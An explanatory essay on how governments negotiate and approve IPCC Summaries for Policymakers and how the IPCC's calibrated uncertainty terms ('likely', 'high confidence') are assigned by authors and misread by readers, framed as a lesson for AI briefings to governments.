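# How the IPCC Negotiates Its Summaries for Policymakers, and What That Suggests for AI Briefings to Governments

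## What a Summary for Policymakers is and how governments approve it

A Summary for Policymakers (SPM) is the short document at the front of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Scientists draft it, and delegates of the member governments then go through it with them line by line until nobody objects. Officials need it because the full reports run to thousands of pages of specialist argument. A minister deciding on sea defences or a carbon tax cannot read all of that and could not check most of it, so in practice the minister relies on the summary.

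Relying on a summary takes a good deal of trust, because whoever shortens a text decides which findings to keep and which qualifications to drop, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell how well those choices were made. The IPCC gives its readers a part in those choices. The result is a negotiated simplification, a shortened account of expert knowledge whose wording is agreed between the experts and its intended users. Scientists, officials and scholars have argued since the 1990s over whether this makes the science clearer or distorts it, leaving readers with a less accurate picture than the full report supports. Governments that take briefings from AI systems on matters their officials cannot verify face a similar difficulty, and the IPCC has more than three decades of experience with it.

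### The IPCC and its reports

The IPCC was established in 1988. The *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, as amended by the IPCC (2013), allow any country that belongs to the UN or to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, to take part. The IPCC uses "the Panel" to mean these governments meeting in plenary. Scientists volunteer as authors, without pay from the IPCC, to synthesise published research. An elected Bureau, headed by the IPCC chair, manages the work.

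The IPCC divides its assessments among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and Working Group III mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. In each assessment cycle, every group produces one large volume, and a Synthesis Report then combines their findings. The fourth assessment report (AR4) came out in 2007, the fifth (AR5) in 2013 and 2014, and the sixth (AR6) between 2021 and 2023. Work on the seventh (AR7) is under way.

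Most of a working group's volume consists of chapters, each with its own executive summary, and authors grade their findings there with defined words for uncertainty such as "likely". The next layer is usually a Technical Summary, and the top layer is the SPM. The Synthesis Report has two layers, a longer report of 30 to 50 pages and an SPM that is expected to be only five to ten pages under the rules.

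Few people outside the field read past the SPM. According to *Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on the approval sessions, the SPM's sentences and figures appear in ministers' speeches, press coverage and UN reports, and go on to shape climate negotiations at home and abroad. Delegates therefore have reason to spend as long as an hour debating a single adjective.

### From outline to final draft

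Governments take part long before there is a text to approve. The IPCC (2013) set out the sequence in its *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication of IPCC Reports*. A scoping meeting of experts, some of them from governments, drafts an outline, and the Panel decides whether to commission the report and with what scope, schedule and budget. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on plenary sessions observed between 2014 and 2022, mentions opposition even at this stage to terms as basic as "fossil fuel".

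The Bureau of each working group then selects the authors, mainly from names that governments and observer organisations put forward, and aims for a spread of scientific views, regions and experience. The authors write a First Order Draft of the chapters, which outside experts review, normally for eight weeks. They then revise it into a Second Order Draft, which is accompanied by the first draft of the SPM. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the SPM. Experts and governments comment in parallel this time, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Each chapter has two to four Review Editors, who do no drafting but make sure that the authors consider the comments properly. The annex on author roles (IPCC, 2024) also requires them to ensure that the text reflects "genuine controversies".

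The authors revise once more, and the IPCC sends the result, called the government review draft, to governments for a last round of written comments on the SPM alone. This draft is the natural text for researchers to compare with what the plenary approves.

The IPCC factsheet *How does the IPCC review process work?* reports that reviewers and governments submitted 206,478 comments on AR6. The working groups' second drafts drew about 124,000 of them. The final government round drew 13,889, which is a lot for three documents of a few dozen pages each. Authors reply in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts, and the IPCC publishes those drafts, comments and replies along with the finished report.

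Authors also use government comments to predict objections in the plenary. De Pryck describes how they and Bureau members consider whether they can defend each statement with the evidence and whether it crosses some government's "red line". When they expect objections to a sentence, they sometimes keep it and defend it in the plenary, and sometimes soften it in advance. A comparison between the government review draft and the approved text would miss the changes made in advance.

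### The approval plenary

The plenary usually lasts a week, or two weeks when it meets online. Delegates sit alphabetically by country. The authors and Bureau members face them from a podium, answer objections and propose new wording, and the draft is edited in track changes during the session. Delegates may come from a weather service or a foreign ministry, and their comments vary accordingly. A small group of countries does most of the talking. De Pryck judges that some comments are political, especially when a country's own interests are at stake, but that most make the text clearer and some provide a needed "reality check" on abstract wording.

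De Pryck drew a flowchart of what can happen to a single sentence. The chair opens it for discussion. If no delegation asks for the floor, the sentence stands. Otherwise, the authors respond and may offer another version. If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair can send them into a huddle, an informal conversation held right away at the back of the hall or in the corridor. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal parallel meeting in a separate room. Two government delegates chair it, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and both must stay neutral. A contact group can run for days. These groups tend to multiply towards the end of the week, which puts small delegations at a disadvantage because they may not have enough people to attend them all.

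The smaller group takes its agreed text back to the plenary, which decides without a vote. If no one objects, the chair treats the text as agreed and moves to the next line.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse different parts of a report in different ways, and the three terms for this are easy to confuse.

| Endorsement | Text it applies to | How governments discuss the text | What the endorsement signifies |
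|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | SPM | Line by line | Governments have agreed the text in detail, and it is consistent with the underlying report |
| Adoption | Longer part of the Synthesis Report | Section by section, about a page at a time | The text fits both its own SPM and the reports it combines |
| Acceptance | Chapters and Technical Summary | No line-by-line discussion | The text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view |

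The working group approves its SPM first, then accepts the underlying report. Both go to the full Panel, which must accept the SPM before it counts as an IPCC report. The Panel may note substantial disagreements but cannot change the SPM's text, on the reasoning that every government was free to attend the working group's session.

Governments have therefore approved only a few dozen pages of an IPCC report. They have endorsed the rest as a whole, but the lead authors remain responsible for its content, and the cover must carry the notice that the report is "not approved in detail". Some researchers would rather policymakers read the chapters and Technical Summaries, because delegates have not haggled over the wording. But because governments have not approved that wording, a negotiator who quotes a chapter at a climate summit carries less weight than one who quotes the SPM.

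### What limits the bargaining

Delegates need each other's agreement on the text, and it has to remain consistent with the chapters.

The consensus rule is stricter in practice than on paper. Principle 10 of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* requires governments to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they fail, those who disagree explain their views and can have them recorded. Scientific differences go in the document itself, and differences over policy or procedure go in the report of the session. A lone objector therefore has no formal veto over a sentence, and the procedure allows a footnote registering the dissent. However, delegations dislike seeing their country named in an SPM, and according to De Pryck they generally ask to have their reservations placed in the minutes. Alternatively, everyone can agree to delete the passage, which tends to leave the authors deeply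 frustrated.

The requirement that the SPM be consistent with the underlying report protects the scientists. The written rule is also modest here, providing only that the chapters' coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to ensure that the SPM matches the findings. The IPCC's factsheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?* is stronger, stating that the authors' participation "ensures" that any change is consistent and scientifically robust. Practice seems closer to the factsheet. De Pryck observes that if a plenary changed a statement against the authors' will, the IPCC would face severe criticism, and that delegates know this. The authors are also under pressure to compromise, because a session that ends without an SPM would waste years of their work.

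This second limit protects against false statements better than against vagueness or omission. If a delegate proposes a false number, an author can point to the chapter and the proposal should fail. A vaguer phrase is harder to reject, since it is often consistent with the precise statement it replaces. The rule does little to prevent deletion, because the finding remains in the chapter and a summary that omits it contradicts nothing. We should therefore expect distortion in an SPM to involve omissions and vague wording more often than errors, and anyone testing the procedure has to look for all three.

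Once governments have approved an SPM, authors may edit the chapters to match it. This rule has aroused suspicion because it can look as if politicians are correcting the scientists' report. IPCC Working Group II describes the editing on its website as a routine step before publication. For the Synthesis Report, the Panel provisionally approves the SPM during the session, and the authors then adjust the longer report where the two differ. Apart from grammar and minor editing, the procedures allow only changes necessary for consistency with the SPM, and lead authors must list those changes in writing for the Panel. If the plenary has settled on a clearer term or a different rounding, using it in the chapter does no harm. But the safeguard depends on the authors having refused, earlier in the week, any wording that the evidence could not support. If they gave way, the later edit would hide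 the discrepancy from anyone who compared only the published texts, and readers would need the written list of changes to find it.

### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

The IPCC defines the SPM as a "policy-relevant but policy-neutral" summary, though people around the organisation often say "not policy-prescriptive" instead of "policy-neutral". Roughly, an SPM may state how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below a given limit and what various measures would cost, but not which limit governments should choose or which measure they should enact. A neutral SPM can still discuss particular policies, because the *Principles* let authors deal objectively with facts that bear on them.

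The border is hard to maintain in practice. When an author presents an assessment of how well a treaty has worked as an empirical finding, a country that signed the treaty or stayed out of it may read it as a verdict. During AR5, governments clashed over a paragraph of this kind about the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Unlike the consistency rule, the neutrality rule gives delegates grounds to object to a sentence that everyone in the room accepts as true. De Pryck worries that governments sometimes use their control over the text to keep out the most politically relevant material, and that this may make the summaries less useful to the policymakers they are meant for.

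### Where the IPCC stands in December 2026

AR7 is well into drafting but still has no publication schedule. The IPCC reported after its session in Bangkok that the Panel had agreed the outlines of the three volumes in February 2025. Authors were selected that August. In October 2026, at Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth session in a row to agree when to publish the volumes. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting traces the dispute to the second "global stocktake", a formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Some governments want all three volumes ready for it.

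That camp includes many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya on the other side, arguing that a longer schedule protects scientific rigour, eases the burden of review and lets more countries take part. That argument has some substance, because the stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028, less than three years after the authors' appointment (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Bomzan also gives the four remaining timetables, all of which put Working Group I in April or May 2028. They differ on the volumes on impacts and mitigation. Two have both finished by October 2028, one delays mitigation to February 2029, and one pushes both into 2029.

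The dispute then extended to the budget, because a budget has to assume a schedule. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent the funds it already held, even on author meetings. Governments resumed the session online on 1 December and agreed a partial budget for one year early on 4 December. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks reports that IPCC chair Jim Skea called it a "severe compromise". The IPCC announced in a press release that work on all planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, calling the release "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

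The online talks also exposed a weakness in consensus by silence, because delegations that could not connect could not object. More than 30 African governments had warned beforehand that poor connections and unreliable electricity would hamper them, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to participate.

The decision on the timetable has been deferred to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea said in April that publishing all three volumes by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. By that reckoning, those who wanted a slower timetable have largely got it without persuading the others.

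The United States has stopped taking part. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the US exit, there is no formal way to leave the IPCC. Any member of the UN or the WMO remains eligible, and a government that wants to leave stops attending. The US had already begun to do so, missing the plenaries of early 2025 and October 2025, its first absences since 1988. It also nominated no authors for AR7 and paid nothing in 2025, after supplying around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. American scientists are still involved, with 55 authors at US institutions across the three volumes. If nothing changes, their government will have no say in the wording of the summaries, though it could return at any session.

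## The defined words for uncertainty and how authors use them

Some of the words that authors and delegates argue over have fixed meanings in IPCC reports. "Likely" refers to a range of probabilities, and "high confidence" to a judgement about the evidence behind a finding. This vocabulary is called calibrated language. A summary leaves out most of the evidence, so these terms are often an official's only indication of how far to rely on a sentence.

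*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules in a few pages, and authors still work from them.

### Likelihood

The likelihood scale ties each term to a range of probability.

| Term | Probability of the outcome | Narrower terms within that range |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | None |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% | Virtually certain |
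| Very likely | 90–100% | Extremely likely, virtually certain |
| Likely | 66–100% | Very likely and all terms above it |
| More likely than not* | Above 50%, up to 100% | Likely and all terms above it |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | None |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Very unlikely and all terms below it |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Extremely unlikely, exceptionally unlikely |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely |
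| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | None |

AR4 authors used the terms marked with an asterisk in a few places, and later authors may use them where they fit.

Most of the ranges are nested. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so every outcome that is very likely is also likely. An author who puts the chance of something at 95% and calls it "likely" is correct, but tells the reader only that the chance is at least about two in three. Mastrandrea and colleagues also treat the boundaries as fuzzy, so the difference between 65% and 67% should matter little.

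An SPM that calls an outcome "likely" is still consistent with a chapter that finds it "very likely", so a delegate who wants a weaker summary can argue for the weaker term. But authors are supposed to choose the wording that conveys the most information, and to prefer a figure such as 90–95% to any of the defined words. They can cite this guidance in the plenary.

"About as likely as not" means that the probability is roughly even. Authors may not use it to mean that they do not know, and must use the other scale for that.

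### Confidence

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five grades of confidence, from very low to very high.

The guidance note illustrates levels of confidence with a grid of nine cells. Confidence rises towards the corner where evidence is robust and agreement is high, but the note does not assign a level to each cell. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow "flexibility", so two teams could rate the evidence and agreement identically and still report different levels of confidence.

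What authors may report about a finding depends on its ratings for evidence and agreement. With robust evidence and high agreement, they give a confidence grade or a probability. With only one of the two, they give a grade or probability where possible and otherwise state just the ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". With limited evidence and low agreement, they state the ratings alone. These instructions cover six of the nine possible combinations, leaving out medium evidence with medium agreement and two others.

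According to the note, confidence has no numerical meaning and should not be read as a probability. Authors should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern and explain why they are reporting such findings. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact, without qualifiers. In every case the chapter must contain a "traceable account" of how the authors weighed the evidence, so that readers can look up the reasons for a grade in the SPM.

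Authors can add a likelihood term only if they know enough about the quantity they are assessing. Suppose a chapter covers future rainfall in a region. If the authors cannot tell whether rainfall will rise or fall, they describe only the evidence and agreement. If they expect a rise but cannot say how large, they give a confidence grade where possible. If they can put a range on the rise, they can attach a likelihood to that range. They can also give the probability of a particular event, or a full probability distribution if they have one.

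Authors should assign a likelihood to an event or a full distribution only when their confidence is high or very high, and they need not state that confidence. A "very likely" with no confidence level beside it therefore implies that the evidence is good. The IPCC's documents are less clear about findings with medium confidence. In the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the working group co-chairs wrote that authors should assign any likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. But the guidance note sets this condition only for events and full distributions, not for ranges, which suggests that authors may give a range a likelihood and state a lower level of confidence beside it. AR6 authors did this in one of their best-known findings.

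In the note, Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that they anchor on figures from earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

### How the rules developed

*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by De Pryck and Mike Hulme, traces the practice back to the first assessment, when only Working Group I used uncertainty language, mostly as probabilities. Working Group II added confidence statements in the second. For the third, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider (2000) wrote the first common guidance, which advised authors to express different kinds of uncertainty in different ways. Working Groups I and II used the guidance, and each chapter team adapted it to its own literature. This made sense to the scientists, but it meant that the vocabulary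 readers saw varied from chapter to chapter.

The AR4 guidance of 2005 was shorter and more systematic, but still let the working groups differ. Working Group I relied mainly on likelihood, Working Group II used likelihood and confidence, and Working Group III rated evidence and agreement. Confidence levels also had numerical values at the time, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

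In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to poorly defined outcomes. The 2010 note kept the five grades but removed their numbers. As a result, "high confidence" does not mean the same thing in a 2013 report as in a 2007 one, and a reader could not tell this from the phrase alone.

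The IPCC deliberately left its 2010 note unchanged for AR6, to keep that report consistent with AR5, and does not appear to have replaced it for AR7. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a paper for an IPCC workshop in February that the Panel has not endorsed, still cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. Any new guidance would now reach authors in the middle of their work, since Working Group I's first draft was open to expert review from 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026).

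### What an estimate of climate sensitivity commits the authors to

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. The AR6 SPM on physical science (2021) gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The AR5 SPM gave no best estimate, and its likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C was twice as wide. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical paper on the two scales, attributes much of the change in method to a wider range of evidence. Earlier assessments relied mainly on climate models, while AR6 authors also used the temperature record, evidence of ancient climates, and physical understanding of the processes involved.

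Under the definitions above, the authors give a probability of at least 66% that the true value lies between 2.5 and 4°C, and at least 90% that it lies between 2 and 5°C. If both probabilities are at their minimum, there is a 24% chance that the value lies between 2 and 2.5°C or between 4 and 5°C, and a 10% chance that it lies outside the very likely range.

The estimate does not specify how that last 10% divides. The chance of a sensitivity above 5°C could be 1% or 9%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a government planning for the worst case. The estimate also doesn't specify how far above 5°C the sensitivity could be. The AR5 SPM had at least called a value above 6°C very unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on such extremes because an improbable outcome can still dominate the risk if its consequences are bad enough.

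The SPM gives high confidence to the lower end of the very likely range but only medium confidence to the upper end, because the authors could not rule out values above 5°C. A minister who quoted "2 to 5°C" without the confidence grades would present the two limits as equally certain.

An estimate of climate sensitivity is also not a forecast, because it doesn't include how much carbon dioxide people will emit or when the warming will arrive.

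### What happens when a reader combines findings

Two findings that are each likely may not be likely in combination, and an official who has to plan for both may overlook this. Suppose a report finds that drought in a region is likely to become more frequent and that demand for water there is likely to grow. If each finding has a probability of 66% and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%, which is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale. With a third independent finding at 66%, the probability that all three are true is about 29%, which is "unlikely".

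These are minimum figures, because "likely" allows for any probability up to 100%. They also assume that the findings are independent. The joint probability is higher if the findings tend to be true together, and can be as low as 32% if they tend to exclude each other. Stronger terms raise the joint probability, but it still falls as more findings are combined. Four independent findings that are each "very likely" can have a joint probability as low as 65.6%, just below the threshold for "likely".

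The same calculation applies to a chain of cause and effect, such as when drought is likely and a poor harvest is likely if drought comes. The 2010 note advises authors to consider evaluating the cause and the effect separately, which at least gives readers the numbers to multiply. Confidence grades can't be combined by calculation, so anyone who merges two findings of medium confidence has to make a new judgement about the result.

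### How authors apply the scales

IPCC authors commonly combine two claims from a chapter, each with its own grade, into one broader claim with a single grade, according to the twelve authors and two IPCC Bureau members whom Scott Janzwood (2020) interviewed. One interviewee said that their team took care to keep the link back to the evidence visible. The interviews were part of a study of the three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and frozen regions. Janzwood also counted the uncertainty terms in the reports' chapters, executive summaries and SPMs.

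Recent SPMs express uncertainty mainly through confidence terms, which made up 79% of all uncertainty terms in the SPM on 1.5°C, 94% in the one on land and over 98% in the one on the ocean. Uncertainty terms have also become more frequent, rising from an average of 4.3 per page in the AR4 SPMs to about 11 in the two SPMs of 2019. *Uncertainty* suggests that authors add some of these terms because they expect governments to ask for clarification in the plenary.

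Janzwood also found that low-certainty statements were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the SPM. Authors said that space is short and that governments can reasonably ask why a summary should include something the scientists are unsure about. The selection therefore happens largely among the authors, before delegates edit the text. This often makes the SPM more useful, but it also gives an incomplete picture of what scientists do not know, and a reader could assume that the whole field is as certain as the summary sounds.

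Herrando-Pérez and co-authors (2019) made another count, which seems to point the other way. They tallied the terms in AR5's volume on physical science and called its tone "remarkably conservative", because the average confidence was medium and the average likelihood term was "likely" or "unlikely". A tally alone cannot establish that, because medium confidence was the right grade if the evidence on many questions was middling. The only way to find out is to compare the grades with the evidence.

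Some of the variation comes from differences in habit between disciplines. In the report on 1.5°C, 71% of the likelihood terms came from a single chapter, which also had 42% of the report's authors with a background in Working Group I. Janzwood's interviewees blamed other inconsistencies on a lack of time and training. Some chapter teams added the uncertainty terms only at the end, once they knew which findings would go into the executive summary. Authors also found it hard to stop using "likely" in its everyday sense. Interviews with so few people, mostly from four chapters, cannot show how common each habit is.

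*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger survey, emailed in 2018 to experts working on AR6 and its special reports. Of the 346 who opened it, between 210 and 247 answered the questions about assigning confidence. Physical scientists reported knowing and using the guidance more than others did. Among them, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. But only 16 physical scientists answered, so a couple of different answers would have changed their figure noticeably.

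Respondents saw seven combinations of evidence and agreement and chose a confidence grade for each. They gave higher grades for stronger evidence and greater agreement, in line with the note, and put somewhat more weight on the evidence. But they also gave grades where the note calls for none. For low evidence with low agreement, 88% chose a grade, although they could have ticked an option to use no confidence statement.

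In the survey, Kause and colleagues asked the experts what numerical range best represented "likely" or "very unlikely" when the term came with high or medium confidence. They counted an answer as correct if it fell inside the official range.

| Wording | Experts whose range fell inside the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
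| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Even among the people who write the reports, no more than half gave a range that matched the definitions, and lay readers stray from them as well. With medium confidence, the experts' ranges also moved towards 50%. They apparently took weak confidence as a reason to think a likely outcome less likely and a very unlikely one more likely, although under the note the probability range should not change. But the question asked which numbers "best" represented the finding, so an expert could have known the official range and still thought another more sensible.

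Several social scientists commented that the scales did not suit their work. One respondent asked how likely it was that mainstream economics is right. Research on how people and institutions behave often compares perspectives instead of measuring a quantity. *Uncertainty* warns that findings authors cannot grade may never become "key findings".

*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) covers quantitative studies of what a policy achieved after it took effect, a kind of social research that is easier to grade. The preprint proposes a procedure and does not measure what authors do. Miersch and colleagues, who include Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note, argue that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could reproduce. In their framework, authors derive the confidence grade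 from a systematic review, which searches for and appraises all the relevant studies by a fixed method. Where no review exists, the preprint sets out intermediate steps.

*Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, an earlier conference abstract by Miersch and Minx, describes how the idea developed. They examined how existing systematic reviews on cutting emissions had fared in the current IPCC report, then refined a framework with IPCC authors and other stakeholders. They modelled it on GRADE, a system from medicine that rates a body of evidence for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Such a checklist would make it easier to see why a finding received medium confidence. It would be worth the extra work if two teams assessing the same studies then agreed on the grade more often than they do today.

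### Whether confidence and likelihood are separate things

Some critics think that using the two scales more consistently would not be enough, because the scales overlap in meaning. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn (2015) argue that the IPCC's concepts of risk and uncertainty are unclear. On one common view, a probability is a person's degree of belief in a claim. If so, an author who has high confidence in a finding already holds a probability for it, and the instruction not to interpret confidence as a probability makes little sense.

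The philosopher of science Nicolas Wüthrich (2017) identified two ways of reading the scales in IPCC reports. Take the statement in the special report on the ocean that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" declined in every month of the year since 1979. It can mean that, overall, the authors are at least 90% sure of the decline. "Very high confidence" would then mean much the same without giving a probability. Or the probability can be the result of a particular analysis, and the authors need a separate confidence grade to show how much they trust that analysis. Wüthrich found the second usage in most cases, and most of Janzwood's interviewees shared it, but one said that "very confident" and "very likely" meant the same thing in practice.

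The guidance partly supports both readings. Mastrandrea and colleagues expect authors to present either a probability or a confidence grade in most cases, as if the two were interchangeable. But they also require high confidence behind some probabilities, which makes sense only if the two are different.

It can also be unclear which part of a sentence a confidence grade covers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) points to an AR5 sentence in which the warming needed to trigger tipping points "remain[s] uncertain" but the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature. The "(medium confidence)" that follows might apply to the rising risk alone or to the whole sentence.

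Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill (2018) replied to the theoretical objection with a model in which both scales serve a purpose. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* illustrates the model with climate sensitivity. The authors collect the probability distributions that the research might support and sort them by plausibility. A small set containing only the most plausible distributions corresponds to medium confidence. Adding the next most plausible produces a larger set, which corresponds to high confidence. To report the chance that sensitivity exceeds 6°C, the authors find the lowest and highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to that outcome.

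In the example, the small set contains two distributions. One gives a chance of almost zero and the other just under 10%, so the authors write "very unlikely (medium confidence)". The larger set has five distributions and might extend the range to 20%, in which case they would write "unlikely (high confidence)". Both statements are correct, but the one with higher confidence is less precise. An official can choose between them according to what is at stake, using the wider, more cautious range for a flood barrier and the narrower one for a decision that is easy to reverse.

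*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not apply this coherently. If the distributions describe objective chances, they misrepresent climate science, because the spread in estimates of climate sensitivity comes mostly from incomplete knowledge. If they describe what IPCC authors believe after considering all the evidence, the authors would need a family of such distributions, and for most climate variables nobody has produced even one. There is also no established method for ranking them by plausibility. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill also suggest that confidence reflects the weight of evidence behind a probability, but if every distribution is based on all the evidence, it is hard to see how the weight could differ between them.

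The practical part of this criticism is strong, because more than nine in ten uncertainty terms in the two 2019 SPMs were confidence grades, and a model that needs probability distributions is of little use for most of those. The model is more useful for the minority of findings with numbers attached. The AR6 range for climate sensitivity, with high confidence in one end and medium confidence in the other, is already close to the kind of statement the model would produce.

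Readers would still have to learn how to interpret such statements, and Kause and colleagues point out that their results show the opposite pattern from the model. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill have ranges widen as confidence rises, whereas the experts in the survey gave wider ranges when confidence was lower. Both patterns can hold, because an author can gain confidence by widening a range, while a reader who sees "medium confidence" gives less weight to the word next to it. But if authors adopted the model and readers kept that habit, a reader would widen a range that the authors had deliberately kept narrow.

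## What readers take from the summaries

The defined terms help officials only if officials read them as intended. Psychologists have tested this repeatedly since AR4 and found much the same misreading each time, although almost none of their participants were officials. Researchers have also surveyed members of parliament about one finding in AR6.

### How people read the probability words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the AR4 report. Twelve used "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and one used "more likely than not". For each sentence, volunteers used a slider to give their best estimate of the intended probability, then the lowest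 and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

One of the four groups saw only the sentences. Another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range within it.

| Term | Official range in AR4 | Median estimate, words alone in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers beside the words |
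|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended, a pattern Budescu and colleagues call regressive. When the terms appeared without numbers, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same value. A plenary that argues over whether to put "very" in front of "unlikely" may be settling a difference that many lay readers will not notice.

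Individual readings also varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70% when they read that the late twentieth century was very likely the warmest 50-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 500 years. When the sentences contained no numbers, 64% of people put at least two of the terms in the wrong order.

Access to the table of definitions made little difference. Excluding "more likely than not", only 6% of the ranges people gave without the table fell entirely within the official range for the term, compared with 13.5% with it. The IPCC also relies on definitions, which it gives once and expects readers to remember.

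Answers would shift somewhat towards the middle even if readers made only random mistakes, because someone who means 95% can err by many points downwards but only five upwards. The results for the negative terms need extra caution, because Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to get three for each term, and some of the new ones are hard to follow. One begins "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Readers who miss the second negative will give a high number for the wrong reason. Sentences that shared a term produced similar answers, which suggests that double negatives were not the main cause of the high answers. But all three sentences with "unlikely" had been rewritten, so there was no original to compare them with.

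In 2012, the same team surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans and found the regressive pattern again. This time, people's readings also varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change, whereas attitudes had shown no consistent relationship with the answers in the 2009 experiment. The later result is more credible on this point because a national sample covers a wider range of opinion than a university town.

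Readers can interpret a vague word to fit what they already think. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take an "unlikely" event to have a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. Two ministers with opposing views could therefore read the same "likely" as different probabilities, each believing theirs was what the scientists meant. In the 2012 survey, people interpreted the words better when numbers were printed beside them, whatever their politics.

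### What printing the numbers achieves

The largest study appeared in 2014 and covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised it for an IPCC meeting on communication. Almost 11,000 people gave valid responses to eight sentences from IPCC reports. One group saw the sentences as published and had the table of definitions, while the other saw the numerical range inside every sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)".

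In every sample, people placed the terms closer to 50% than the authors intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

| Term | Estimates inside the official range, words plus table | Estimates inside the official range, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
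| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Adding numbers roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms and raised the average across all four from 27% to 40%. It also made interpretations more similar across languages. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar test on 924 people, using the US intelligence agencies' scale. They compared several ways of supplying the numbers, and only putting them in brackets in the text helped substantially.

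Even so, three in five answers in the 2014 study fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Some readers were probably inattentive. Others may have given their own estimate of the event's probability, as IPCC experts seem to have done in the survey by Kause and colleagues. Clearer wording can't do much for readers who understand the sentence but disagree with it.

Budescu also recommended changing the definitions. He and three colleagues derived new ranges from the numbers that Americans attach to the terms in everyday use, then applied them to the answers of Australian and British participants. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But the IPCC's ranges for the extreme terms are narrow, and answers are more likely to fall within a wider range. If "very likely" started at 80%, more readers would interpret it correctly, but they would learn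 less from it.

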